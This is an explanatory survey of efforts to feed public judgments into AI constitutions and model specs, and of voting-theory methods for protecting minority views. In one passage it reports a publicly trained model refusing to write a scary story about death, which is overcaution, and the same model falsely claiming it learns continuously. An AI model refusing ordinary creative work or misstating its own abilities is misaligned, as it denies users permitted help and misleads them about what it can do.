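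Milder statements about the same values passed easily. The constitution contains one principle that favours the common good and another that favours respect for human autonomy. Participants thus endorsed both values but disagreed about which should take priority when they conflict, and the constitution gives no guidance on this. The researchers acknowledged that they had left trade-offs between principles to the model. A model can't avoid making these trade-offs, so in practice the training process determines which value takes priority.

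### How the public's list compared with the company's

The public constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the two lists together and estimates that they share roughly 50% of their concepts and values. The researchers got this figure by labelling each principle with a one- or two-word summary, looking for matches and discussing the doubtful cases.

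The overlap figure is too imprecise to show how removed Silicon Valley can be from everyone else, which is how Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) read it. The figure depends on how broadly one defines a concept. The researchers hesitated, for instance, over whether a public principle against sexual harassment matched a company principle against harassing language in general. Seed statements also raised the overlap. One of the two matches that Anthropic offers as examples, about human rights to freedom and equality, began as a seed statement based on the company's constitution.

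The public list puts more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity and on answers that are easy to understand, and it more often describes good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour. It also has the principle about access for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list lacked. Here the public added something for a demographic minority that the company's staff had missed.

Anthropic's list also had four principles about not offending people from non-Western, less industrialised or poorer backgrounds. The public list has none, even though the organisers included a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives among those they started the vote with. The public list does have a general principle about accepting people of different races and religions, which partly fills the gap. But most of the people the four principles protected live outside the United States and had no vote.

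### Two models with different constitutions

The researchers trained two models to find out what difference the public's principles made. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a smaller model, to keep costs down. The "Public" model used the public constitution and the "Standard" model used Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness, the prompts and the random seed.

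The first versions of both models were unpleasant to use. A user who typed "hey" might get an apology for previous inappropriate and harmful responses. The researchers attributed this to too much emphasis on harmlessness in training, and they reduced that emphasis.

They then compared the two models with each other and, as a check on the training, with the released Claude Instant 1.2.

| Test | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
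|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (language understanding) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The public constitution did not make the model less capable. The Elo scores come from human raters, who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. Elo is a rating system from chess, and a gap of 22 points means raters would choose the higher-rated model about 53 times in 100.

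The harmlessness result is hard to interpret because the paper describes it inconsistently. The row is labeled "Harmfulness" in the original table, but in the text Huang and colleagues call the measure harmlessness. They describe the gap as only just statistically significant, then conclude that people found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*. Their earlier blog post reported no significant differences. Raters most likely found the Standard model very slightly more harmless, but the difference is small under any interpretation.

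The clearest difference between the models was in social bias. The BBQ benchmark gives a model a short text, asks a question that the text does not contain enough information to answer, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. For example, the text might mention a young and an old job applicant, and the question might ask which was bad with computers. The Public model had lower bias scores than the Standard model on all nine social dimensions, with the largest improvements on disability and physical appearance. The researchers called the overall difference "clear but small".

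The remaining test, OpinionQA, compares a model's answers to opinion polls with those of real Americans. Although the Public model was trained on the public's principles, its answers were less like the public's than the Standard model's were, scoring 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this happened because the Public model declined to give an opinion more often, which would make sense for a model that had learned to be impartial.

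### Did the model do what the public wanted?

CIP called the exercise a success, citing the model's lower bias and equal performance on other tests. Both are desirable, but neither shows that the model follows the public's wishes. If participants had voted for principles that encouraged stereotypes, a model that followed them faithfully would have scored worse on BBQ, because the best possible score on that test is the same whatever people vote for.

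The public origin of the principles may not have caused the improvement, because the two constitutions also differed in length, style and repetition, any of which might affect bias. The Public model was less biased than Claude Instant 1.2, which had no public constitution, on only six of the nine dimensions. Still, the large improvement on disability fits well with the principle about access, so the content of the public's list may well have contributed.

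Huang and colleagues say they did not measure adherence to the constitution. They instead give example conversations, using prompts that two of them wrote to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model said it had no view on such controversial claims. Most participants who voted for factual accuracy would surely prefer the Public model's answer.

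In a less reassuring example, the Public model refused to write a scary story about death, while the Standard model wrote it. The refusal apparently came from a principle favouring the "least scary" response. People who voted for a chatbot that isn't scary may have been thinking of a sinister machine, and probably few of them wanted to ban ghost stories.

Something similar happened when the researchers asked whether the models could learn new things. Voters wanted an AI that learns from its mistakes, and one public principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". The Public model enthusiastically replied that it was designed to learn continuously, although ordinary conversations don't change a released model. The Standard model said, more accurately, that it could not learn from new experiences.

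In a third example, the researchers asked each model whether it agreed with a principle against giving information without high confidence that it is valid. They counted the Public model's answer as agreement because the answer began by agreeing that accuracy should be a high priority. But the answer then warned that withholding information because of low confidence could limit transparency, which is nearly the opposite of the principle.

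The training data may also have weakened the link. Both models learned from the same prompts. The researchers later called this "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. For instance, a principle that favours creativity can't have much effect on a model if the prompts are mainly attempts to get harmful answers.

Kyrychenko and colleagues tested how well a model follows individual principles, using Anthropic's list rather than the public's. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on the list's 58 principles. They then gave 300 prompts to this model and to a version without the constitution, and had another copy of Llama judge which response fitted each principle better. The trained model won only 45.5% of the comparisons, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. It did best on a principle against aggression, at about 63%,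 and worst on one about ethical sensitivity, at 23%.

The trained model tended to do better on principles that discourage a specific behaviour and worse on abstract ones that encourage something good. This is a concern for the public constitution, because more than half of its principles encourage good behaviour. The result may not carry over to Anthropic's models, because Llama-3-8B is small, the training method was simpler and the judge could have made mistakes. Still, it shows that training a model on a principle doesn't guarantee that the model absorbs it.

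The most direct test would be to show participants pairs of answers and ask which is closer to what they meant. Huang and colleagues suggest a related step, giving people examples of model behaviour while they vote. Those examples might have revealed the problem with the ghost story before anyone trained a model.

### Is this majority rule?

Caputo objects that the exercise amounts to a kind of majority rule. The model would apply the principles that most participants chose to every user, including those who reject them. He grants that all democracies have this weakness. But people use chatbots in private, for decisions in their daily lives, and he thinks there may be good reasons to let them choose their own AI's values instead of imposing the public's morality on them.

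Huang and colleagues chose group-aware consensus because it helps protect against the "tyranny of the majority", and they argued that low polarisation makes any subgroup less likely to reject the result. The score gave Group B, the smaller group, a veto. Caputo writes that the majority won on the divisive statements. That may be true of the vote totals, but neither of the two statements he mentions made it into the constitution.

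But a group can use its veto only to block a statement, not to get one adopted. When the groups disagreed about prioritising marginalised communities, the statement failed and its supporters got nothing. The score also gives no special weight to people who disagree with the rest of their group, and a statement can pass the 0.723 threshold even if quite a large number of them object. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to AI, criticises the process for offering "no formal guarantees" and for ignoring established results in that field.

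No scoring rule can fully answer Caputo, because he also objects to everyone having to live with the same principles. That objection applies at least as strongly to a constitution written by company staff, which also binds every user and which far fewer people had any say in. It is better understood as an argument against a single constitution than against letting the public write it.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a middle way in which each provision is labelled as settled, contested or deliberately left open. They argue that a text written to resolve every disagreement merely presents some people's views as consensus. A contested provision would include one or more minority versions with the same standing as the main one, and the same people would draft every version so that the minority's text is not worse written. Developers could then have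 the model explain the range of views, follow the main version by default, or hand the decision to a human.

Under this scheme, the clash between the common good and individual liberty could have stayed in the public constitution, with both sides recorded. But Beltoft and colleagues would allow the "contested" label only for disagreements about values that divide whole constituencies and persist after informed deliberation. The 2023 participants voted without discussing the question with one another, so nobody knows whether their disagreement would have lasted.

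## Other exercises that fed public judgments into rules for models

Polis formed its groups from the votes, so nobody knew beforehand whose agreement a statement would need. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) instead named the groups in advance when they worked with members of the US public on guidelines for AI assistants. The guidelines covered medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. The project was part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI.

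### Policies from a collective dialogue

The researchers used Remesh, a platform for written discussion among hundreds of people. A moderator sends participants background material and open questions. Each person writes an answer and then votes on a small selection of other people's answers, so most cells of the vote matrix stay empty, as on Polis. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, while Remesh predicts how that person would have voted by combining a language model with a statistical model of voting patterns.

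Each policy went through five steps:

1. Between 200 and 300 people learned about the issue, discussed it and suggested what an assistant should do.
2. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, turned the suggestions with the broadest support into 30 to 40 draft clauses, from which the organisers chose 7 to 15.
3. Experts from the organisers' personal networks revised the draft. Doctors, for example, wanted the assistant to know which medical sources to trust most, so the organisers added a ranking with medical societies' guidelines at the top.
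4. A new group of participants criticised the draft and wrote arguments for and against it, and the organisers revised it again.
5. About 1,000 people read the final policy and the arguments, and voted.

In the second step, "broadest support" meant the highest agreement rate in the least supportive group. If 90% of Democrats, 80% of independents and 60% of Republicans agree with a suggestion, it scores 0.6, unless some age group, religion or other named group agrees less.

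In the final votes, most participants supported the policies on medical advice (75%), vaccines (78%) and wars and conflicts (81%). Support in the least supportive named group was between 70% and 75%. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

The vaccine result is the most impressive, because the researchers chose the subject for how it divides Americans politically, yet at least 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported the policy. The policy was also specific enough to dispute. Under one clause, the assistant should trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two contradict each other. Somebody could reasonably object to that, but it is hard to object to a principle favouring the response with "the most good qualities".

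These figures probably overstate support for the policies somewhat. Participants were more excited about AI than Americans in general, and the more excited participants were more supportive. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be as much as 10% lower in the most skewed case. Support also rose during the final survey, after participants had voted on the individual clauses. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of deliberation, but people who have just approved most of a policy's clauses may find it awkward to reject the whole policy.

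### Public aims, expert rules

A quarter of participants did not support the policy on medical advice. Some may have wanted different outcomes, while others may have wanted the same outcomes but doubted that these rules would achieve them. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two kinds of disagreement. They imagine Alice, who is judging a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she has no medical training and may prefer a reply that makes things worse. Her choice depends on both her values and her predictions about what each reply would do. The researchers therefore asked the public only about aims and left the rules to experts.

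They tested this on three kinds of conversation about mental health: requests for information, non-urgent problems, and high-risk situations such as imminent danger of self-harm. For each kind, about 300 people on Remesh proposed good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. GPT-4 condensed the proposals that an estimated 50% or more of each named group agreed with, and about seven mental health professionals improved the wording. Another 300 or so people then voted on the resulting objectives. The researchers kept an objective if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every named group, thresholds they call "somewhat arbitrary". One objective that passed was for the user to avoid impulsive actions.

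Between 96% and 98% of participants supported each list of objectives as a whole, including at least 92% of every named group. An earlier policy on mental health, made with the 2023 process, had 76% support.

The experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of conversation, with help from GPT-4. They judged whether following each rule would make each objective more or less likely. A rule's weight is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over the objectives. A language model grades a chatbot's reply on every rule, from −1 if the reply breaks the rule to 1 if it follows it, and the reply's score is the weighted average of the grades. For example, a reply that follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2 scores

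(0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5

To check the scores, experts judged directly how well 65 replies served the objectives. Their judgements closely matched the scores (the correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match). Konya and colleagues suggest that developers could use the score to train models or to check them before release, but they did not train a model themselves.

The near-unanimous support is less informative than it seems, because the public voted on objectives while the experts made the hard choices. Almost everybody wants a user in crisis to take positive action. People may well disagree about whether a chatbot should then alert somebody, but the public had no vote on rules of that kind. Experts should settle such a disagreement where it is about facts. But it may also be about how far to respect the user's privacy or independence, and seven professionals have no special authority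 on that question. One of their rules is that the model should not give unsolicited advice on personal decisions, which is at least partly a view about autonomy.

### Groups named in advance and groups found in the votes

Naming groups protects only the minorities that someone thought to name. The 2023 project used age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. The mental health project added household income, use of AI and excitement about AI. It did not include experience of mental illness, although people who have been through a crisis may want quite different things from a chatbot than people who haven't.

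Small groups are also hard to measure. In 2023 the researchers drew the boundaries so that every group had at least 100 participants, about a tenth of the final sample. *Chain of Alignment* reports that 6% of American adults are Asian, 2% are Jewish and 1% are Muslim. A representative sample of 1,000 would therefore include only about 60 Asian, 20 Jewish and 10 Muslim participants, and under the same minimum, organisers would have to merge each group with others or leave it out. A minimum size is reasonable because a figure of 70% support among 100 people already has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

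Early in the process, a small group's apparent opinion is mostly the software's prediction. In the mental health project, participants submitted more than 1,000 statements, and about ten people voted on each. With 300 participants, that means the software predicted roughly 97% of the votes. A group that made up a tenth of the sample would have cast about one real vote per statement. The later ballot used real votes, so it could reveal that a group disliked an objective, but it could not recover a statement that the software had wrongly predicted to be unpopular.

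Clustering can miss a minority's disagreement. Suppose 1,000 people vote and 100 of them are disabled. Of the non-disabled participants, 95% agree with statement 1, but only 30% of the disabled participants do. On most other subjects, disabled people vote like everyone else, so the software spreads them evenly across its two opinion groups.

Two hundred participants disagree with statement 2, as do 5% of the other 800. The 200 are equally common in every age group, religion and party, but they vote alike on many other statements, so the software puts them in their own group.

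| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall approval | 88.5% | 76% |
| Lowest approval in a named group | 30% | about 76% |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.78 | about 0 |

Statement 1 would have passed the threshold of 0.723 for the 2023 public constitution, despite the objections of most disabled participants, but it would not pass both thresholds in the mental health project. Statement 2 would pass both, although 24% of participants reject it, and would have fallen short of the constitution's threshold.

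Konya and colleagues point out that the lowest-group score works with any division of the participants, so organisers could use both kinds of group. However, naming groups requires collecting personal information, and Huang and colleagues avoided a demographic breakdown partly to protect privacy. Adding groups also means that fewer statements pass, because each statement needs enough support in every group. Some would fail by chance, because the lowest of many imprecise figures tends to be too low.

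A minority still can't use a veto to get its own proposal adopted. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process has no direct way to handle questions that need a decision but lack a consensus.

### Ranked answers and the Model Spec

For its 2025 survey on the Model Spec, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and did not use groups. A third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts for which the ideal behaviour is debatable, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices and wrote criteria for judging the answers, without reading the Model Spec.

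When people voted for a chatbot that isn't scary, they could not see that the resulting model would refuse to write a ghost story. Ranking actual answers lets people see what they are choosing, at least for the prompts the company has selected.

OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, then compared its rankings with the participants'. Participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

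The evidence for the company's conclusion that people largely agree with its document is weaker than it sounds. The ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, as the company admits, so it might match people's choices for reasons unrelated to the document. The average could also hide a minority who often disagreed with the model. If nine tenths of participants agreed with it 85% of the time and the rest only 35%, the average would still be 80%.

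OpenAI's researchers then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would narrow the biggest gaps. In one approach, a language model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated approach missed, such as the value participants would place on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent.

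OpenAI staff had the final say and, after an internal review, adopted some proposals, postponed some and set others aside. One adopted change reworded a clause on political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). According to the news site LLMBase, the two main proposals that OpenAI did not adopt would have allowed tailored political content and erotica for adults. The company was concerned that tailored political content could be used for mass persuasion and manipulation. It also noted that participants had judged the answers involving erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

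These are reasonable concerns, but participants had no chance to respond to them. The researchers also did not ask participants whether the final changes reflected what they had meant. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority in the Model Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that matter most. The researchers concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements for future work.

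### What has reached released models

At the end of 2026, public input has very little influence on released models. The clearest case at Anthropic is a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding this principle from Collective Constitutional AI. That is a success for the exercise, but it is one principle out of 75, and Anthropic's staff chose it.

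Anthropic replaced its list of principles in January 2026, and its announcement mentions neither the disability principle nor the public vote. The replacement, *Claude's Constitution*, names an employee, Amanda Askell, as the primary author and thanks 17 outside commenters. They included a Vatican official and a California judge, according to the Harvard Gazette. Several Claude models also commented on drafts and often supplied first-draft text. The acknowledgements do not mention a public sample, so the models seem to have had a more direct part in writing the document than the public did.

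Anthropic also listens to outsiders in other ways. One of its meetings with scholars led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, and Anthropic found markedly less misaligned behaviour in several internal tests. It also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Such answers describe people's hopes, but a developer can't tell from them which principle should take priority when two conflict.

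OpenAI has used public surveys more than once. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) describes pilot studies with about 1,000 people that informed some of the changes to the Spec. The larger exercise followed in August. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in such methods.

The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec seems to draw little on such exercises. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users guide the model within the bounds set by both. OpenAI invited the public to comment on the new text, but neither Infobae nor CNA reports that a survey or vote informed its five values.

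The revision did give individual users more say over style. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style instructions because it wants answers to suit each person's language, culture and preferences. Someone with unusual tastes can gain more from this than from a vote they would lose, but only on matters the company lets users decide.

Both companies now rely less on separate rules and more on explanations of values meant to guide a model's judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies this by citing situations that a model's instructions don't address. The change may well improve behaviour, but it makes public input harder to trace. In 2023 anyone could follow a participant's sentence into a numbered list of training principles, but a sentence that staff work into a long explanation is much harder to find, and its effect on the model is harder to test.

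## What can be proved about minority views

Group-aware consensus is a formula, so anyone can calculate how many objectors it lets a majority override. Computer scientists have also proved what a list of statements can guarantee to minorities, and how many votes it takes to find a list that meets the guarantee. These results hold whatever people are voting about, but they use different definitions of minority protection, and two of those definitions are incompatible.

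### How many objectors a statement can survive

To enter the 2023 public constitution, a statement needed a score of at least 0.723, a cutoff the researchers chose to match the length of Anthropic's own list. Assume that there are two opinion groups and that everybody votes agree or disagree on every statement, and leave out the smoothing. If a share d1 of the first group and a share d2 of the second object to a statement, it passes when

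(1 − d1) × (1 − d2) ≥ 0.723

Neither factor can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.723. This guarantees that a statement fails if more than 27.7% of any opinion group objects to it.

The share of participants who must object to block a statement depends on which groups they belong to. If all the objectors are in one of two equal groups, the statement can pass until they make up 27.7% of that group, or about 14% of all participants. If they are spread evenly across both groups, the limit is 15%, found by solving (1 − d)² = 0.723, where d is the share of each group that objects. If they are all in a group that contains 80% of participants, the limit is 0.277 × 0.8, or about 22% of all participants.

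| Where the objectors are | Most objectors a passing statement can have | Score if 12% of participants object |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over both groups | 15% | 0.77 |
| All in one of two equal groups | 14% | 0.76 |
| All in a group with 80% of participants | 22% | 0.85 |
| All in a group with 20% of participants | 6% | 0.40 |
| In a group of their own | 0% | 0 |

In all five rows, the last column describes the same vote, in which 12% disagree and 88% agree. The statement passes in the first three rows and fails in the other two only because the software grouped people differently based on their other votes. The protection therefore depends on whether the software detects the minority as a group.

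The actual groups in 2023 had 708 and 386 members. If all of them had voted on a statement, it could have passed with as many as 196 people objecting if they were all in the larger group, but with no more than 106 if they were all in the smaller one.

Smoothing barely weakens the veto at such a high cutoff, because a group that hasn't voted gets a default rate of one half, which is still too low for a statement to pass.

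### Why the number of groups matters

Scores also fall as the number of groups rises, because each extra group multiplies the score by a number below 1. If 90% of each group agrees with a statement, for example, that number is about 0.9.

| Opinion groups | Score at 90% approval in each | Approval needed in each group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 92% |
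| 5 | 0.59 | 94% |

With three groups the statement just passes, and with four it fails, although people's opinion of it is the same. This matters more because the number of groups is often not a stable fact about the participants, as Gelauff's recalculations showed. A developer who used the figure of 0.723 for a conversation with five groups would apply a much stricter standard than the researchers did in 2023.

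The scaling problem is easily fixed by taking the square root of the score for two groups, the cube root for three and so on, which gives 0.9 in every row. This does not remove the deeper effect that dividing people into more groups gives smaller minorities a veto. A view held by 8% of participants may be able to block a principle if the software divides them into four groups, but not if it divides them into two.

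### The same approvals from different people

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij, Procaccia, Rubin-Toles and colleagues, 2026) examines what kind of agreement these scores reward. The same team objects to using a single fixed division of the participants. In the paper's example, 100 people are in groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them approve a statement. Those 60 could be 42 from the larger group and 18 from the smaller, in proportion to the groups' sizes, or 30 from each.

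| | Approvals in the group of 70 | Approvals in the group of 30 | Product (Polis) | Minimum (Remesh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Equal numbers | 30 (43%) | 30 (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Polis's product is higher for the second pattern, even though most of the larger group rejects the statement in that pattern. The product effectively counts pairs of approvers from opposite groups, and there are 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs in the first pattern and 30 × 30 = 900 in the second. Remesh's minimum, the approval rate in the least supportive group, is higher for the first pattern.

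The product thus gives extra weight to members of a small group, provided the software has found that group. It is also higher when the objectors are all in the same group. In the original division, all 40 objectors belong to one group and the score is 0.43. Redrawing the boundary so that both groups have 50 members, with 30 approvers and 20 objectors in each, lowers the score to 0.36. Anyone who thinks a large, like-minded group should be able to stop a proposal would want the opposite. Blair and colleagues see arguments both ways and prefer a score that ignores how objectors are distributed.

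These differences may be rare in practice. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that the minimum and the product track each other closely in data from Polis conversations with two groups.

### Averaging over many divisions

Blair and colleagues' own proposal scores statements without using opinion groups. For every other statement on the list, the software divides the participants into those who approve it and those who don't, then measures how well the statement being scored does on both sides. The score is the average of these results. A statement about privacy would score well if both supporters and opponents of every other statement, such as one about free speech, approved it.

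In one version, the result for each division is the lower of the two approval rates, as on Remesh. In another, called pairwise disagreement, it is

4 × w × (1 − w) × a1 × a2

where w is the share of participants on the first side, and a1 and a2 are the approval rates on the two sides. This has a simple interpretation. Take every pair of people who approve a statement, find the share of all statements on which the two disagree, and add up these shares. Apart from a constant, the total is the statement's score.

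The researchers prove that a score must be an average of this kind if it meets three conditions. The first two are hard to object to. The score must treat all voters alike, and it must stay the same if every voter is duplicated. The third is that if two lists of statements are joined, the score on the combined list is the weighted average of the scores on the two parts. The result depends mostly on this third condition, which rules out a veto because no single division of the participants can ever decide the outcome.

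A minority's objection lowers a statement's score much more if the minority also votes as a bloc on many other statements. Suppose 10% of participants object to a statement that everyone else approves, and there are 100 other statements. On 30 of these the minority votes as a bloc against everyone else, and on the other 70 its members split between the two sides in the same proportions as everyone else. The lower approval rate is 0 for each of the 30 divisions and 0.9 for each of the other 70, so the average is 0.63. If the minority votes as a bloc on only one other statement, the average is 0.89, close to the 0.9 the statement would get if the objectors split like everyone else on all 100.

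So a minority's objections now count even if it isn't detected as a group, but it can no longer block outright. Pairwise disagreement is even less favourable to small minorities. The factor 4w(1 − w) is 1 for an even split but 0.36 when a statement sets 10% of people against the rest, so the divisions that matter most to a small minority get the least weight.

The case for the new scores rests more on their stability. Blair and colleagues used complete ballots from surveys at the 2002 and 2007 French presidential elections. In each survey, more than 2,500 voters marked all the candidates they approved of. The researchers ranked the candidates by each score, deleted some of the votes, and ranked them again. When they deleted votes at random, the Polis score's ranking became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half the votes remained, while the new scores' rankings stayed largely reliable.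 When they imitated Polis's statement routing, the Polis ranking at low voting rates tended to be negatively correlated with the ranking based on all the votes. In the median Polis dataset in a public library of voting records, people had cast only 15.5% of the possible votes.

Even with every vote available, the Polis score ranked the centrist François Bayrou 11th of 12 candidates in 2007, while both new scores ranked him first. In another check, the researchers re-formed the groups in a Polis conversation with 371 statements, using the same votes but a slightly different procedure. Most statements kept roughly the same rank, but at least one score changed by 0.565, more than enough to move a statement across a cutoff of 0.723.

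This is good evidence that the Polis score is fragile, but weaker evidence that the new scores are right, because the researchers compared each score with its own ranking on the full data. Even a score that ranked candidates alphabetically would have matched perfectly. Elections with 12 or 16 candidates also differ from conversations with hundreds of statements. On three smaller datasets, the Polis score did nearly as well as the others.

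### How much should a minority be able to block?

A cutoff on overall approval gives small minorities no blocking power. If a rule accepts whatever 60% of people approve, the other 40% can't stop anything, however strongly they feel. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) start from this problem, pointing out that an approval rate can't distinguish scattered, mild objections from those of a close-knit minority that considers an option among the worst available.

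The remedy adapts the proportional veto, which Hervé Moulin published in 1981. Under this idea, a fifth of the voters should be able to rule out the fifth of the options they like least. Voters rank the options and mark which they find acceptable. A set of voters blocks an option if none of them accepts it and all of them prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. Larger sets need a smaller share. Nobody has to sort people into groups beforehand, because any set of voters that meets these conditions can block an option.

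For example, 100 people rank four chatbot answers. Some put answer D last and find it unacceptable, and everybody else accepts it. Under the basic rule, it takes 26 people, just over a quarter, to block D. Dong and colleagues prefer a version that compares the number of objectors with the number of people who accept the option, rather than with the total number of voters. Then 21 people are enough, because 21/79 is more than a quarter. This version also never accepts an option that fewer than half of the voters approve.

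The researchers tried these rules on 319 cases in which annotators had ranked four AI answers to an ethical prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of the cases, simple majority approval accepted at least one answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. The basic veto rule accepted an answer without majority approval in 52 cases. The preferred version accepted no answers of either kind.

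This seems a better model for judging answers than for Polis, where nobody ranks anything. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) develops a version that needs only approvals and gives more power to voters who approve more options. Blair and colleagues found that it doesn't suit online conversations. If every statement on the list also appears in its negative form, any consistent person approves exactly half the list, so everyone has the same power.

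### Getting a minority's statement onto the list

None of these vetoes can add a minority's own proposal to a constitution. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) looked for a method of selecting statements that can. They begin with the simplest method, which is to choose the statements with the most approvals. Suppose 51 of 100 participants approve of the same ten statements and the other 49 approve of ten different ones. The top ten statements would then all have 51 approvals, and the list would include nothing that the 49 support.

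A condition from the theory of committee elections, called justified representation, rules this out. With n voters, a selection of k statements satisfies the condition if, in every group of at least n/k voters who all approve some common statement, at least one member approves a selected statement. With 100 participants and ten places, any ten people who approve a common statement are a large enough group. The 49 therefore qualify, and the top-ten list fails the condition.

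Extended justified representation also accounts for a group's size. If a group is ℓ times as large as the minimum and its members all approve at least ℓ of the same statements, at least one member must approve ℓ or more of the selected statements. The group of 49 is more than four times the minimum, so at least one of them must approve four or more. Because they all vote alike in this example, all 49 approve at least four.

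Proportional approval voting, a known method, always satisfies both conditions. Each participant adds 1 to a list's score for the first statement on it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the method picks the list with the highest total. In the example, the first statement from the majority's set adds 51 points and the second adds 25.5. The first statement from the minority's set adds 49, so the method picks it before a second one from the majority's set. Continuing this way fills the ten places with five statements from each set.

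This protection differs from a veto because it holds even if the majority dislikes the minority's statements. It also applies to every possible group of sufficient size, so nobody needs to identify the minority in advance. For a list of 75 statements chosen by 1,002 people, a group needs only 14 people to qualify.

### Finding such a list when most votes are missing

The method requires organisers to know which statements the same people approve, but participants in Taiwan's Uber conversation voted on only about 5% of the statements on average.

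Halpern and colleagues first consider organisers who decide in advance which statements each participant will see. Suppose a list has two places. Half the participants approve only statement 1, and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3. A fair list must include statement 1, but all three statements have 50% approval. The organisers can tell them apart only if somebody votes on at least two of the three. They don't know in advance which pairs matter, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of statements, so the number of participants must grow as fast.

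In worse cases, the difference shows up only when someone votes on a larger combination of statements. By computer search, the researchers found a case where the number of participants must grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that rate, a conversation with twice as many statements needs 2,048 times as many people. They conclude that showing statements by a fixed plan is impractical.

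That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the proof. The theorem gives a rate of growth, so a conversation with a few hundred statements might still need only a modest number of people. An organiser is also unlikely to meet anything like the trap, since the proof uses a list of about 7,300 selected statements to bring the chance of a fair list down to one half. But the simpler version with three statements involves nothing unusual, and it shows a real danger in relying on separate approval rates.

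The proposed remedy is to let earlier votes determine what later participants see. The software starts with any k statements. It shows each new participant the current selection and some other candidates, and estimates how much each candidate would add to the selection's score. Then it adds the best candidate, removes the statement whose loss lowers the score least, and repeats until no candidate would add much. Polis's routing also responds to earlier votes, but it favours statements that many people agree with, which does little to help a minority get its view noticed.

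With this method, the number of participants needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. But the guarantee is still impractical at realistic sizes. For 275 statements, ten places, 20 votes per person and 95% certainty, the formula for the basic method gives about 880 billion participants. This is an upper limit for the worst possible pattern of opinion, so it is a poor guide to ordinary conversations, for which the evidence has to come from experiments.

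Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, found a similar gap between theory and practice. They aimed to maximize coverage, the number of people who approve at least one selected statement. They too proved that far fewer votes are needed if the software can adapt, but their simpler method still needs about 433,000 votes to be sure of a good result when choosing eight of 1,000 statements. On 18 Polis datasets, showing each person only one batch of about 20 statements gave roughly 85% to 95% of the coverage that the same method achieved with every vote.

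### How the methods did on real conversations

Halpern and colleagues tested their selection methods on 13 Polis datasets with between 31 and 1,719 statements. They selected lists of five, seven and ten statements from each dataset, for a total of 39 problems. The conversations were over, so they used software to predict the missing votes. The adaptive methods could then query each participant's votes on about 20 statements, while the approval count had access to all the votes.

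The test measures how much adding one more statement could raise a list's score under proportional approval voting. If the possible gain is small enough, the list is certain to satisfy extended justified representation. Lists based on approval counts failed this test in 38% of the problems. The best adaptive method, which reuses old votes and shows promising statements more often, passed in 83% of the problems and came fairly close in the rest. A simpler adaptive method often failed because it had too few participants.

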